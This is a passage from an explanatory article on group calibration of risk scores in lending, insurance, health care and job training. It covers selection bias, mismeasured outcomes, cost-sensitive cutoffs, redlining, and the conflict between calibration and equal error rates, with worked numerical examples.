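| A, rejected | 1,000 | 160 | 16% |
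| B, approved | 1,200 | 96 | 8% |
| B, rejected | 800 | 184 | 23% |

A model fitted to the approved borrowers predicts 8% for everyone and looks calibrated in both groups. If the lender dismisses the officers and approves applicants on the score alone, 9% of group A and 14% of group B will default. The model underpredicts by one point in A and by six in B, where the officers had rejected a larger share of applicants and the rejected ones were riskier. Checking calibration only on approved borrowers can also show errors that do not exist. A model that predicted 9% for A and 14% for B would be right for all applicants but would appear to overpredict B's risk by six points among approved borrowers.

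The problem depends on why the lender rejected people. If it used only the recorded facts, approved and rejected applicants with the same facts would default at the same rate. Statisticians then call the rejected applicants' outcomes "missing at random", and a model can estimate their default rate from similar approved borrowers if there are enough of them. A strict cutoff may leave no approved borrowers below it, in which case the model can only extrapolate. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reports that Lending Club, a US online lender, funded nobody with a credit score below 662 in 2014, and that 66% of declined applications were below that level.

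If the lender also used information that was not recorded, the outcomes are "missing not at random", as in the table. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject applicants with a court judgment for debt, when the scoring model does not take such judgments into account.

Kozodoi and colleagues also had rare evidence on what happens when a lender stops selecting borrowers. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those approved in the normal way. This difference alone does not prove miscalibration, since a good score would predict more defaults among people the lender normally rejects. However, testing the model on normally approved borrowers made it look better than it was. The resulting estimate of its mean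 squared error, which was about 0.18 on the random sample, was off by 0.03. The study did not report results by group.

#### Reject inference and its limits

Lenders use reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest version counts all of them as defaults. Parcelling sorts them into bands by score and assigns each band a default rate, usually higher than the rate among approved borrowers in the same band. Reweighting gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants. Heckman's method models approval and default jointly, which allows for unrecorded reasons for the lender's decision but requires assumptions about how the unexplained parts of approval and default are related.

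The gains from reject inference have been small. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reviewed earlier studies of augmentation, a simple form of reject inference, and found no significant improvement in any of them. On the Monedo data, Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine corrections, and five performed worse overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. Their own method performed best. It adds only rejected applicants whose outcomes it can predict with confidence, and it reduced the share of bad loans among the applicants the model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. Counting every rejected applicant as a default raised the share to 31.4%.

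They had more success in estimating how well a model would perform. Their procedure draws a simulated outcome for each rejected applicant from a prior estimate of that person's risk, calculates the model's performance on all applicants, and repeats this many times. This reduced the error in estimates of mean squared error from 0.03 to 0.007. The prior is a weak point for group calibration, because if it comes from a score that underpredicts default in group B, the simulated outcomes will repeat the error and the check will not detect it.

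*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that when the reasons for rejection are unrecorded, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is adequate. One proposed solution is a "shadow variable", a fact that predicts repayment but has no influence on approval once the analyst accounts for repayment and the other facts. Bücker looked for one in a German bank's records of 9,780 applications, 4,000 of them accepted. An earlier analysis that Bücker co-wrote had used months at the current address as the shadow variable, but this hardly predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. None of the other 12 characteristics was suitable either, nor were any of the six in 1.8 million Lending Club applications.

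Bücker reasons that a lender that predicts repayment well will use every characteristic that helps, so the ones it ignores predict little. The German data are therefore of very little use for working out how the bank chose applicants. The estimated odds of acceptance for good risks were between 1.6 and about 630,000 times those for otherwise identical bad risks, and even that range is approximate.

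A lender can avoid these assumptions by approving a small random sample of applicants, as Monedo did, but it has to bear the losses. The sample must also include enough people from each group. A group that made up a fifth of Monedo's sample would have about 390 members, too few to reliably detect even the four-point error in group B under the flat 10% score.

### The model predicts the wrong outcome

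A score can be calibrated for the outcome in the data and still be wrong about what the decision-maker cares about. In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*) studied commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th.

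The study compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015 with their later costs and their health. The score was well calibrated by race for costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

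The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers to care and to differences in how the health system treated Black patients. An accurate prediction of Black patients' costs therefore underestimated their need. In a simulation that removed the health gap at the cutoff, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

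They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome:

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The choice of outcome changed who would receive help much more than it changed how well the models found expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the model instead predicted an index of health and cost, this excess fell by 84%.

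Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because they had a second measure of need. An analyst with only the cost data would have concluded that the score was fair to both groups. An analyst can also miss an error when an organisation tracks the right outcome but records it with bias. Suppose 12% of borrowers in each group miss enough payments to default, but staff quietly grant extensions to some members of A, so a quarter of that group's defaults are never recorded. The recorded rates are then 9% for A and 12% for B. A model that predicts exactly these rates will pass every check of group calibration, however large the sample, because the check uses the same records. An employer that trains a hiring model on biased performance ratings has the same problem.

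Detecting this fault requires measuring the outcome another way, such as with bank records of missed payments or an audit of how staff classify cases. That measure can also be biased. The study counted only chronic conditions that a doctor had diagnosed, so it understated the gap if Black patients' conditions went undiagnosed more often.

### Conditions change

A score that was calibrated when the lender built it can become miscalibrated when circumstances change more for one group than another. Suppose a model correctly predicts default rates of 9% for group A and 14% for group B, and then an industry that employs many members of B cuts jobs. Default rises to 10% in A and 20% in B. The model now underpredicts default by one percentage point in A and six in B.

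The lender will notice that defaults have risen from 10% to 12% overall. If it multiplies every prediction by 1.2, the total will be right again, but the scores will be 10.8% for A and 16.8% for B, which overpredicts defaults in group A and still underpredicts them in group B. Relief payments could cause the opposite error if they reached one group more than the other, and the error would reverse when the payments ended.

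An analyst can detect such changes by comparing predictions with outcomes separately for each group and each quarter of new loans. But if default means falling 90 days behind within two years, a full check can only cover loans made at least two years ago. Counting payments that are 30 days late gives an earlier warning, although the link between early lateness and eventual default may also have changed.

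### The decision changes the outcome

When lenders and employment offices act on a prediction, they can affect whether it comes true. Suppose 10% of group B would default on a lender's standard terms, but the model predicts 14%, so the lender raises their interest rate from 10% to 25%. On a three-year loan of $10,000, that increases the monthly payment from $323 to $398. If the extra $75 causes enough borrowers to miss payments, 14% will default at the higher rate, and the score will look calibrated even though it overstated the group's risk on standard terms.

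Help has the opposite effect. An employment office might predict that 60% of a group will still be out of work in a year and offer them all training. If only 50% are out of work a year later, the model appears to overpredict their risk. If the office then refits it to these results without recording who was trained, the group's scores will fall and its members may lose the training that helped them. Obermeyer and colleagues considered this possibility too, and ran several tests to rule out a large effect of the care programme on the health measures they used.

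A calibration check on past cases cannot distinguish a prediction that was correct anyway from one that came true because of the decision based on it. To tell them apart, the modeller first has to specify which decision the prediction assumes, for example by predicting default at the standard interest rate. The lender can then offer that rate to a random sample of people with high risk scores, or compare borrowers just above and just below a pricing cutoff, who have almost the same predicted risk but pay different rates.

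## What a group error costs in a loan decision or a price

The cost of a group error depends on how the decision-maker uses the score. A lender that approves or refuses applicants at a cutoff may lose nothing from a large error if the error doesn't change any decisions, whereas an insurer that charges each customer the predicted cost passes the whole error on in the price.

### The break-even cutoff

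Suppose a lender gains $800 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $7,200 on a loan that ends in default. If an applicant's true risk of default is p, the lender's expected profit is

(1 − p) × 800 − p × 7,200 = 800 − 8,000p.

This is positive when p is below 800/8,000, or 10%. In general, the lender should approve the loan if

p < gain / (gain + loss).

The rule is a special case of one that Elkan (2001) states in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome. The formula changes if refusals also have a cost. For example, if turning away someone who would have repaid costs the lender $200 in later business, the cutoff rises to 1,000/8,200, or about 12%.

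A lender that sees only the score can make two kinds of mistake near the 10% cutoff:

| | Predicted risk | True risk | Decision | Result for the lender | Result for the applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underprediction | 8% | 12% | Approve | Loses $160 per loan on average | All get loans, and 12 in 100 default |
| Overprediction | 12% | 8% | Refuse | Misses an average profit of $160 | None get loans, though 92 in 100 would have repaid |

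The lender bears the direct cost of underpredicting default risk. Most of the borrowers gain from the error, but those who default lose too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* lists fees, penalties and damage to future credit among their losses. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, model how a loan changes the borrower's later credit score. A risky applicant in their model can end up worse off with a loan than without one. For example, if repayment raises a score by 10 points and default lowers it by 100, borrowers with a 12% risk of default lose 3.2 points on average.

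When a lender overpredicts a group's default risk, both the lender and the applicants lose, and the lender is less likely to discover the mistake. Underprediction leads to unexpected defaults, but refused applicants have no repayment record that could show the score was wrong. A lender that corrects only the errors it can see will therefore tend to correct those that favoured a group and leave those that harmed one.

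### When an error changes no approval

An error affects approvals only if the predicted risk and the true risk are on opposite sides of the cutoff. The lender then loses, compared with the right decision,

(gain + loss) × |true risk − cutoff|.

If the score and the actual default rate are on the same side of the cutoff, the decision is right and this cost is zero. In the earlier table for group B, people with scores of 5%, 15% and 31% defaulted at rates of 8%, 15% and 25%, yet a lender with a 10% cutoff would make the right decision at every score. But it would earn a profit of $160,000 on the 1,000 approved loans instead of the $400,000 it expected.

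Another lender could lose money by using the same score. If it gained $560 from each repaid loan and lost $7,440 on each default, its cutoff would be a 7% predicted chance of default. It would approve the same 1,000 people and lose an average of $80 on each.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes the calibration decision loss, which is the payoff that people lose by acting as if the predictions were calibrated. An analyst can calculate it for one decision or take the worst case over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A lender with a fixed cutoff mainly needs the loss for its own decision. The worst case is more useful to a credit bureau, which sells one score to many lenders and does not know their cutoffs.

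A group error amounts to a wrong cutoff. If a score understates risk by four percentage points for everyone in one group and overstates it by four points for everyone in another, a 10% cutoff admits people with true risks of up to 14% in the first group but only up to 6% in the second. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) uses this equivalence to argue that a fair procedure requires calibration, because a miscalibrated score subjects some people to an inappropriate cutoff. In a medical example from the 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, doctors who used a model without race to screen patients for diabetes at a predicted risk of 1.5% would in effect screen White patients at 1% and Asian patients at 3%.

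### When the score sets a price

When a lender uses the score to set a price, any error in predicted risk makes the price wrong, even an error too small to change an approval decision. Suppose the lender approves everyone and charges just enough to cover expected losses. Each borrower who repays must then contribute $7,200 × p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk of default. This is $626 at a risk of 8% and $982 at 12%. If borrowers with a predicted risk of 8% default at 12%, the lender loses about $313 per loan. If they default at 9%, it still loses about $78 per loan, although the same one-point error would not change any decision at a 10% cutoff.

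Insurance works the same way. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders with average claims of $500 and charges each of them $500, leaving aside expenses and profit. Claims average $560 for the 2,000 members of group B and $485 for the 8,000 members of group A.

| Group | Policyholders | Premium | Average claims | Difference per person | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | $500 | $485 | +$15 | +$120,000 |
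| B | 2,000 | $500 | $560 | −$60 | −$120,000 |

The insurer breaks even, so its accounts show no problem. Group A pays for the error.

The premium is also autocalibrated, because customers who pay $500 cost the insurer $500 on average. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) explains that each set of customers with the same premium therefore finances itself, which rules out systematic subsidies between customers with different premiums. Autocalibration still allows subsidies among customers who pay the same amount, such as the $120,000 here. The guide focuses on customers who are covered for different lengths of time. A low-risk customer who pays $50 a month for ten months and a high-risk customer who pays $100 a month for five both pay $500, so a check on total premiums can miss errors in the monthly rates.

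#### Adverse selection

The transfer from A to B may not last if customers can switch insurers. A rival that recognizes members of A can offer them cover for $490 and make $5 on each. If half of them leave, the first insurer's average claims rise to $510 and it loses $10 per policy. Raising the premium to $510 gives the remaining members of A a stronger reason to leave, and once they have all left, group B pays $560.

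This is adverse selection, in which the customers who stay cost more than average to insure. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* cites preventing it as an advantage of premiums that match claims. How far the process goes depends on how many customers compare prices and whether rivals can identify those who cost less to insure. If the law stops every insurer from using group membership and no other information reveals it, the rival cannot make its offer, and members of A can avoid the transfer only by buying less insurance.

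#### Correcting the group average

An insurer can remove the transfer between groups and still charge individuals the wrong amount. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study what happens when an insurer sorts policyholders into classes, charges everyone in a class the same price, and then moves money between classes.

Suppose the insurer in the example divides its policyholders into two regions of 5,000 people. The north contains 3,000 members of A and all 2,000 members of B, with average claims of $515. The south contains the other 5,000 members of A, with average claims of $485. If each region pays its own average, members of B underpay by $45. The insurer can correct this with a $45 surcharge in the north and a $45 rebate in the south:

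| | Average claims | Premium at regional average | Premium after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, north | $485 | $515 | $560 |
| B, north | $560 | $515 | $560 |
| A, south | $485 | $485 | $440 |

The average premium in each group now equals the group's average cost, $485 for A and $560 for B. But members of A in the north pay $75 too much, and those in the south pay $45 too little. The mean squared difference between premium and expected claims is four times as large as before. An auditor who looked only at group averages would count the change as an improvement.

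#### Evidence from loan prices

Lenders make these errors in practice. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans arranged by a US online platform in 2019. If prices reflected risk accurately, loans to different groups should have earned similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

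The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a model from the same data. It overpredicted default for women and underpredicted it for Black borrowers, which matches the pattern of returns. The pricing policy does not explain the gaps, because the platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and Black and male borrowers were among the riskier groups. However, the estimates rely on race and gender inferred from names and other personal details. Coots and colleagues also note that lower-risk borrowers often reject an offer or look for better terms elsewhere, as in the insurance example.

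### When there is a fixed number of places

An employer with ten vacancies, or an employment office with a limited training budget, ranks people and accepts those at the top, so only the order of the scores matters. If a model underpredicts everyone's risk by ten points, the same people get the places. But if it underpredicts only one group's risk, members of that group can rank below people who need help less.

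Suppose an office has 1,000 training places for the jobseekers most likely to be out of work in a year. It has to choose between two sets of people:

| Group | People | Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 1,000 | 55% | 65% |

The office gives every place to group A and reaches 600 people who would otherwise have stayed unemployed. Choosing group B would have reached 650. By the office's own measure, its performance falls by less than a tenth, but group B gets no places instead of all of them. If the predicted risk for group B had been 61%, the office would have made the right choice, even though the score would still have been four points too low.

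The main effect is a transfer between applicants, because every place one group loses goes to someone else, whereas a loan wrongly refused at a fixed cutoff may benefit no one. In the example, the office also assumes that training helps everyone equally. If training helps people at moderate risk more than people at high risk, ranking by risk will select the wrong people even if the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

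### The case for a single cutoff

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that a decision-maker who values outcomes equally for everyone does best with one cutoff for all groups. Their example was the detention of defendants before trial, but the reasoning carries over to loans. Let d(X) be 1 if the lender approves an applicant with facts X and 0 if it refuses. Let p(X) be the true risk given those facts and c the break-even cutoff. The lender's average profit per applicant is

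(gain + loss) × E[d(X) × (c − p(X))].

Approving an applicant raises the lender's expected profit if p(X) is below c and lowers it if p(X) is above c, so the lender maximizes profit by approving everyone below c, whatever their group. If it instead used cutoffs of 8% for group A and 12% for group B, it would refuse members of A with a 9% risk, who would bring in an average profit of $80 each, and approve members of B with an 11% risk, on whom it would lose an average of $80 each.

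A similar argument applies to a group-calibrated score. People with a score of s have a true risk of s in every group, so no policy that uses only the score and group membership earns more than a single cutoff at c. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a single cutoff is also best when the number of places is fixed, with the cutoff set to fill those places. They also prove that equalizing approval rates or false positive rates generally requires a different cutoff for each group, which is one source of the dispute over error rates.

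#### Its assumptions

The proof assumes that the gain and loss are the same for every applicant. If a lender can recover more from borrowers with collateral, so that a default costs it $3,200 instead of $7,200, the break-even cutoff for those borrowers is 20%. With a 10% cutoff, the lender would reject loans it could expect to profit from. The cutoff should then vary with the cost of default, so the average cutoff may differ between groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* adds that a decision-maker who dislikes uncertainty may also have reason to depart from a single cutoff.

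Each decision must also have a value that does not depend on the others. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a university wants a diverse student body, because the value of admitting one student depends on who else gets in. It can also fail for loans, because a foreclosure can lower the price of the house next door.

Another assumption is that only immediate effects count. Suppose an applicant with a 10% risk of default who repays a first loan has an 8% risk on the next. The lender expects to break even on the first loan and make $160 on the second, and it can refuse a second loan to anyone who defaulted. If repayment lowers every borrower's risk by two percentage points and everyone who repays takes out one more loan, the lender profits from approving first-time applicants with risks of up to about 10.9%.

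Valdrighi and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point end up, on average, less costly to the lender if they are accepted than if they are refused. Then a policy that accepts more disadvantaged applicants can improve both the lender's later results and the measured fairness of its decisions. They tested this with US credit scores for Black and White consumers and found that policies that gave fairness little weight did worse than fairer ones. However, they assumed how much repayment and default would change each score, so the experiment shows what could happen under those assumptions. The theorem also supports a more lenient cutoff for any group, advantaged or not, whose members improve after borrowing.

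#### Best for whom

The loan cutoff that maximizes a lender's profit may not be best for applicants, and counting their interests can raise or lower it. A lender that gains $800 from a repaid loan and loses $7,200 from a default breaks even at a 10% probability of default. If the borrower gains $400 from a repaid loan and loses $1,200 from a default, the combined break-even point is 1,200/9,600, or 12.5%. If default costs the borrower $5,000 instead, the combined break-even point is about 9%.

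*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that a single cutoff can serve each community's interests and those of the whole population, because borrowers get the benefits of a loan and bear the costs of default, and most effects on neighbours stay within the same community. This argument is less convincing for ordinary loans than for crime, the paper's other example, because lenders bear much of the cost of default. A group whose members narrowly miss the cutoff could therefore gain from a more lenient rule at the lenders' expense.

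If the lender approves all 10,000 applicants with a flat score of 10%, it makes $80 on each member of group A and loses $320 on each member of group B. Each total is $640,000, so the lender breaks even. With a group-calibrated score, it would approve all of group A, refuse all of group B and earn $640,000. The correction benefits the lender by ending group A's subsidy of group B, but it also denies loans to the 86% of group B who would have repaid.

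### What calibration can hide

The single-cutoff argument is strongest when the score uses all the relevant information, which calibration does not guarantee. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a default rate of 20%. In both, 800 people have a 5% risk and 200 have an 80% risk. The lender's files distinguish between these people in one group but not in the other:

| | Scores | Calibrated? | Approved at a 10% cutoff |
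|---|---|---|---|
| Group with informative files | 5% for 800 people, 80% for 200 | Yes | 800 |
| Group with uninformative files | 20% for everyone | Yes | 0 |

Every score matches the default rate among the people who receive it, and the lender applies the same cutoff to everyone. The lender still refuses 800 people in the second group who are as safe as those it approves in the first. Each of those loans would have been worth $400, so the lender misses $320,000 in profit. Given the information it has, the lender is right to refuse the whole group, because the average loan to its members would lose $800. Relaxing the cutoff would therefore mean lending at a loss, so the remedy is better information.

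Uninformative scores can also favour a group. If the cutoff were 25%, the lender would approve everyone in the second group, including the 200 people with an 80% risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release all White defendants and detains anyone with a score above 30%. Both Black and White defendants reoffend at a rate of 20%. The official sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40% but gives every White defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated, but the official detains only Black defendants. In general, uninformative scores pull people towards their group's average, which helps the group if that average is on the favourable side of the cutoff and harms it otherwise.

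Real credit scores are less informative for some groups, though the difference is much smaller than in these examples. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that a widely used score fitted the repayment records of minority mortgage applicants 7% to 9% less well than those of other applicants.

#### Redlining

A lender can also make its scores less informative on purpose. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Within each zip code, Black and White applicants default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with higher default rates. The bank bases its scores on zip code alone and ignores income and credit history.

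Suppose there are two zip codes with 1,000 applicants each:

| Zip code | White applicants | Black applicants | Default rate and score | Decision at a 10% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 100 | 6% | Approve all |
| South | 200 | 800 | 14% | Refuse all |

The scores are calibrated for both races. The bank refuses 800 of the 900 Black applicants (89%) and 200 of the 1,100 White applicants (18%). Suppose income and credit history would have shown that 60% of the applicants in the south, of either race, had a default risk of only 4%, while the rest of the southern applicants had a risk of 29%. The bank has then refused 600 creditworthy people, 480 of them Black. Each loan would have been worth $480, so the bank has given up $288,000.

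That lost profit distinguishes this bank from one that predicts risk as well as it can. Economists call it taste-based discrimination when someone gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group. Competition might discourage it, since another lender could collect the missing facts and take the good borrowers. In the example, the facts are worth $288 per applicant in the south, so a lender seeking profit would collect them if doing so cost less. If it cost more, even a lender with no wish to discriminate would rely on the zip code.

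A calibration check cannot show why risk scores are imprecise. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that someone can add random noise to accurate risk estimates, refit the model and get scores that are still calibrated and look plausible. An auditor with only scores and outcomes therefore cannot tell whether the lender had poor data or discarded useful information. To find out, the auditor needs the data the lender held or could easily have obtained, and can then test whether a model using that data separates good borrowers from bad ones more accurately within each group.

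## Calibration or equal error rates: the proof that they conflict and the moral dispute

A lender can use a group-calibrated score and still refuse creditworthy people far more often in one group than in another. Critics who find this unfair often ask instead for balance (equal average scores across groups among people with the same outcome) or, for yes-or-no decisions, equal error rates.

The two standards came into conflict in 2016, in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that people with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova,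 2017) examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found support for both claims. The score was approximately calibrated by race, but its error rates differed between Black and White defendants across the range of cutoffs.

### Why an imperfect score cannot meet both standards

The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues takes only a few lines. Let b be a group's base rate of default, x the average score of the members who repay, and y the average score of those who default. The group's average score is (1 − b)x + by. If the score is calibrated for the group, its predicted defaults equal its actual defaults, so

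(1 − b)x + by = b, or x = b/(1 − b) × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But b/(1 − b), the odds of default, is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so both equations can hold only if 1 − y = 0, which makes y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who defaults then has a score of 100% and everyone who repays has a score of 0%, so the predictions are perfect. If the base rates are equal, a lender can satisfy both standards by giving everyone the shared base rate as a score.

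The proof applies however the lender produced the scores, including by human judgement. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the same conflict between equal error rates and sufficiency, so the conflict also affects credit scores that aren't probabilities.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the 8,000 applicants in group A and the 2,000 in group B each have a default risk of either 5% or 30%, and the lender can tell which from its files. The groups still default at 9% and 14%, and the cutoff is still 10%.

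| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 5% score (approved) | 6,720 | 1,280 |
| Applicants with a 30% score (refused) | 1,280 | 720 |
| Average score of people who would repay | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| Average score of people who would default | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 30% | 30% |
| People who would repay but are refused | 12.3% | 29.3% |
| People who would default but are approved | 46.7% | 22.9% |

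The lender refuses creditworthy members of group B more than twice as often as creditworthy members of group A, even though every score is correct and the lender applies the same cutoff to everyone.

### The same conflict in approvals and refusals

Chouldechova derived an identity that links the error rates in each group. If refusal counts as a prediction of default, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of applicants who are refused among those who would repay, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share who are approved among those who would default. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who would default.

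Wrongly refused people make up (1 − b) × FPR of the group, and correctly refused people make up b × (1 − FNR). The first quantity divided by the second is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranging gives

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR), their false positive rates must be proportional to their odds of default. With a PPV of 30% and an FNR of 50%, the false positive rate is 11.5% at a base rate of 9% and 19.0% at a base rate of 14%.

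In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the two groups had equal PPVs and false negative rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as high. The ratio was larger because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which, by the identity, raises their false positive rate further. The gap therefore does not prove that COMPAS overstated the risk of Black defendants.

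Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, the average penalty for people who would not reoffend differs between groups by the extra penalty times the difference in false positive rates. By the same calculation, if being refused a loan costs a creditworthy applicant $400, the average loss among creditworthy applicants in the table is $49 in group A and $117 in group B.

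### What approximate versions allow

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a lender can come close to meeting both standards only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Suppose 9% of group A and 14% of group B default, and a calibrated score gives defaulters the same average in both groups. Unless the score is perfect, people who repay will have an average score 1.65 times as high in group B as in group A. Greater accuracy doesn't change this ratio, but it shrinks the difference in percentage points, from 5.1 points if defaulters average 20% to 1.3 points if they average 80%.

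The lender can also accept some miscalibration. Elzayn and Goldin measure miscalibration as the difference between the groups' outcome rates at the same score. For the flat 10% score, which satisfies balance, that difference is five percentage points.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can sometimes equalize a single kind of error across groups, but only by making predictions worse for the group with the smaller error. Their method picks members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate, which preserves calibration. They proved that no calibrated score can achieve this equality with fewer errors, unless the modeller can improve the predictions for the other group.

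In the table above, defaulters have an average score of 18.3% in group A and 24.3% in group B. To equalize these averages, the lender would have to ignore the files of about 58% of group B and give each of those people a score of 14%. With a 10% cutoff, it would then refuse about 740 members of B whom it previously approved and whose true risk is 5%. The gap between the two groups' average scores for people who repay would also grow, from 4.2 to 5.2 points. The lender could not equalize the scores of people who repay, because even ignoring every file in group A would only raise their average there to 9%, still below the 12.3% in group B.

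Pleiss and colleagues found the same range of results in real data. In a model of income, they could equalize one error rate for men and women, but the gap in the other widened. In a heart-disease dataset of 906 adults, they compared middle-aged and older people on a weighted sum of errors that counted missed cases three times as much as false alarms. The two groups already had similar totals, so little had to change. For COMPAS, no calibrated version could equalize the false positive rates. They suggest that choosing one standard may be best, and that the most useful change to COMPAS would be better data on the group with the larger errors.

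Some philosophers have instead looked for a weaker version of calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies and which is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. The practical conflict remains, because if base rates differ and an imperfect score has equal error rates, people with the same score must default at different rates depending on their group.

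### The case for calibration

The usual moral argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, puts this in terms of evidence. If a 10% score corresponds to a 9% risk in one group and a 14% risk in another, a person who takes the score at face value overestimates the risk for applicants in the first group and underestimates it for those in the second. Hedden argues that this seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

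Hedden also has an argument against the rival standards. Imagine that everyone in a population receives a coin at random, and that each coin carries a label with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label, reports it as that person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, so it seems perfectly fair. Suppose the coins also land heads exactly as often as their labels imply:

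| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of those people | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 31% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that come true | 75% | 60% |

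The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but they fail all ten other statistical standards that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are equal. The error rates differ because Room 2 has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 50%, and those flips are harder to predict. If a fair predictor can have unequal error rates, fairness does not require equal error rates. Hedden says the argument also works for loan default, if each score equals the borrower's true probability of default and people enter the rooms at random.

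This is a strong argument against treating every difference in error rates as unfair, but a weaker defence of calibration. The predictor in the example is automatically calibrated because it uses each person's exact chance, which lenders rarely know. The lender that gives all 10,000 applicants a 10% score has the same facts about everyone, and it may not know that the groups default at different rates. Its score is miscalibrated for both groups, but it is hard to say that the lender treats anyone differently because of their group. The argument from evidence is more convincing once the lender knows, or could easily find out, that the score is wrong.

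Hedden discusses a similar case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone in one room has a 10% chance of heads and everyone in the other has a 30% chance. The only way to calibrate the scores is to use room membership. Calibration then conflicts with the idea that a fair predictor should ignore group membership, and Hedden suggests that if we have to give up one of them, it should be that idea.

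#### People and coins

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that predictions about people differ morally from predictions about coins and so may need different standards. Hedden's coin predictor uses a fact about each person's own coin, whereas a lender judges an applicant by how other, similar people repaid. An applicant can reasonably object to being judged by strangers' records, and the objection is stronger if the lender's facts describe the applicant's group poorly.

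The reply shows that the coin case does not settle what fairness requires of credit scores. But it does not show that unequal error rates are unfair, since a single cutoff produces unequal rates whenever one group has more people near the cutoff.

Because people are assigned to rooms at random, the two rooms would have almost the same mix of coins and almost the same error rates if each held thousands of people. A large gap between real groups therefore suggests that group membership is related to the facts behind the score. Hedden accepts that such a gap can be evidence of unfairness, and that race, unlike a room, is tied to historical oppression and influences the facts that a model uses.

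### Belief and action

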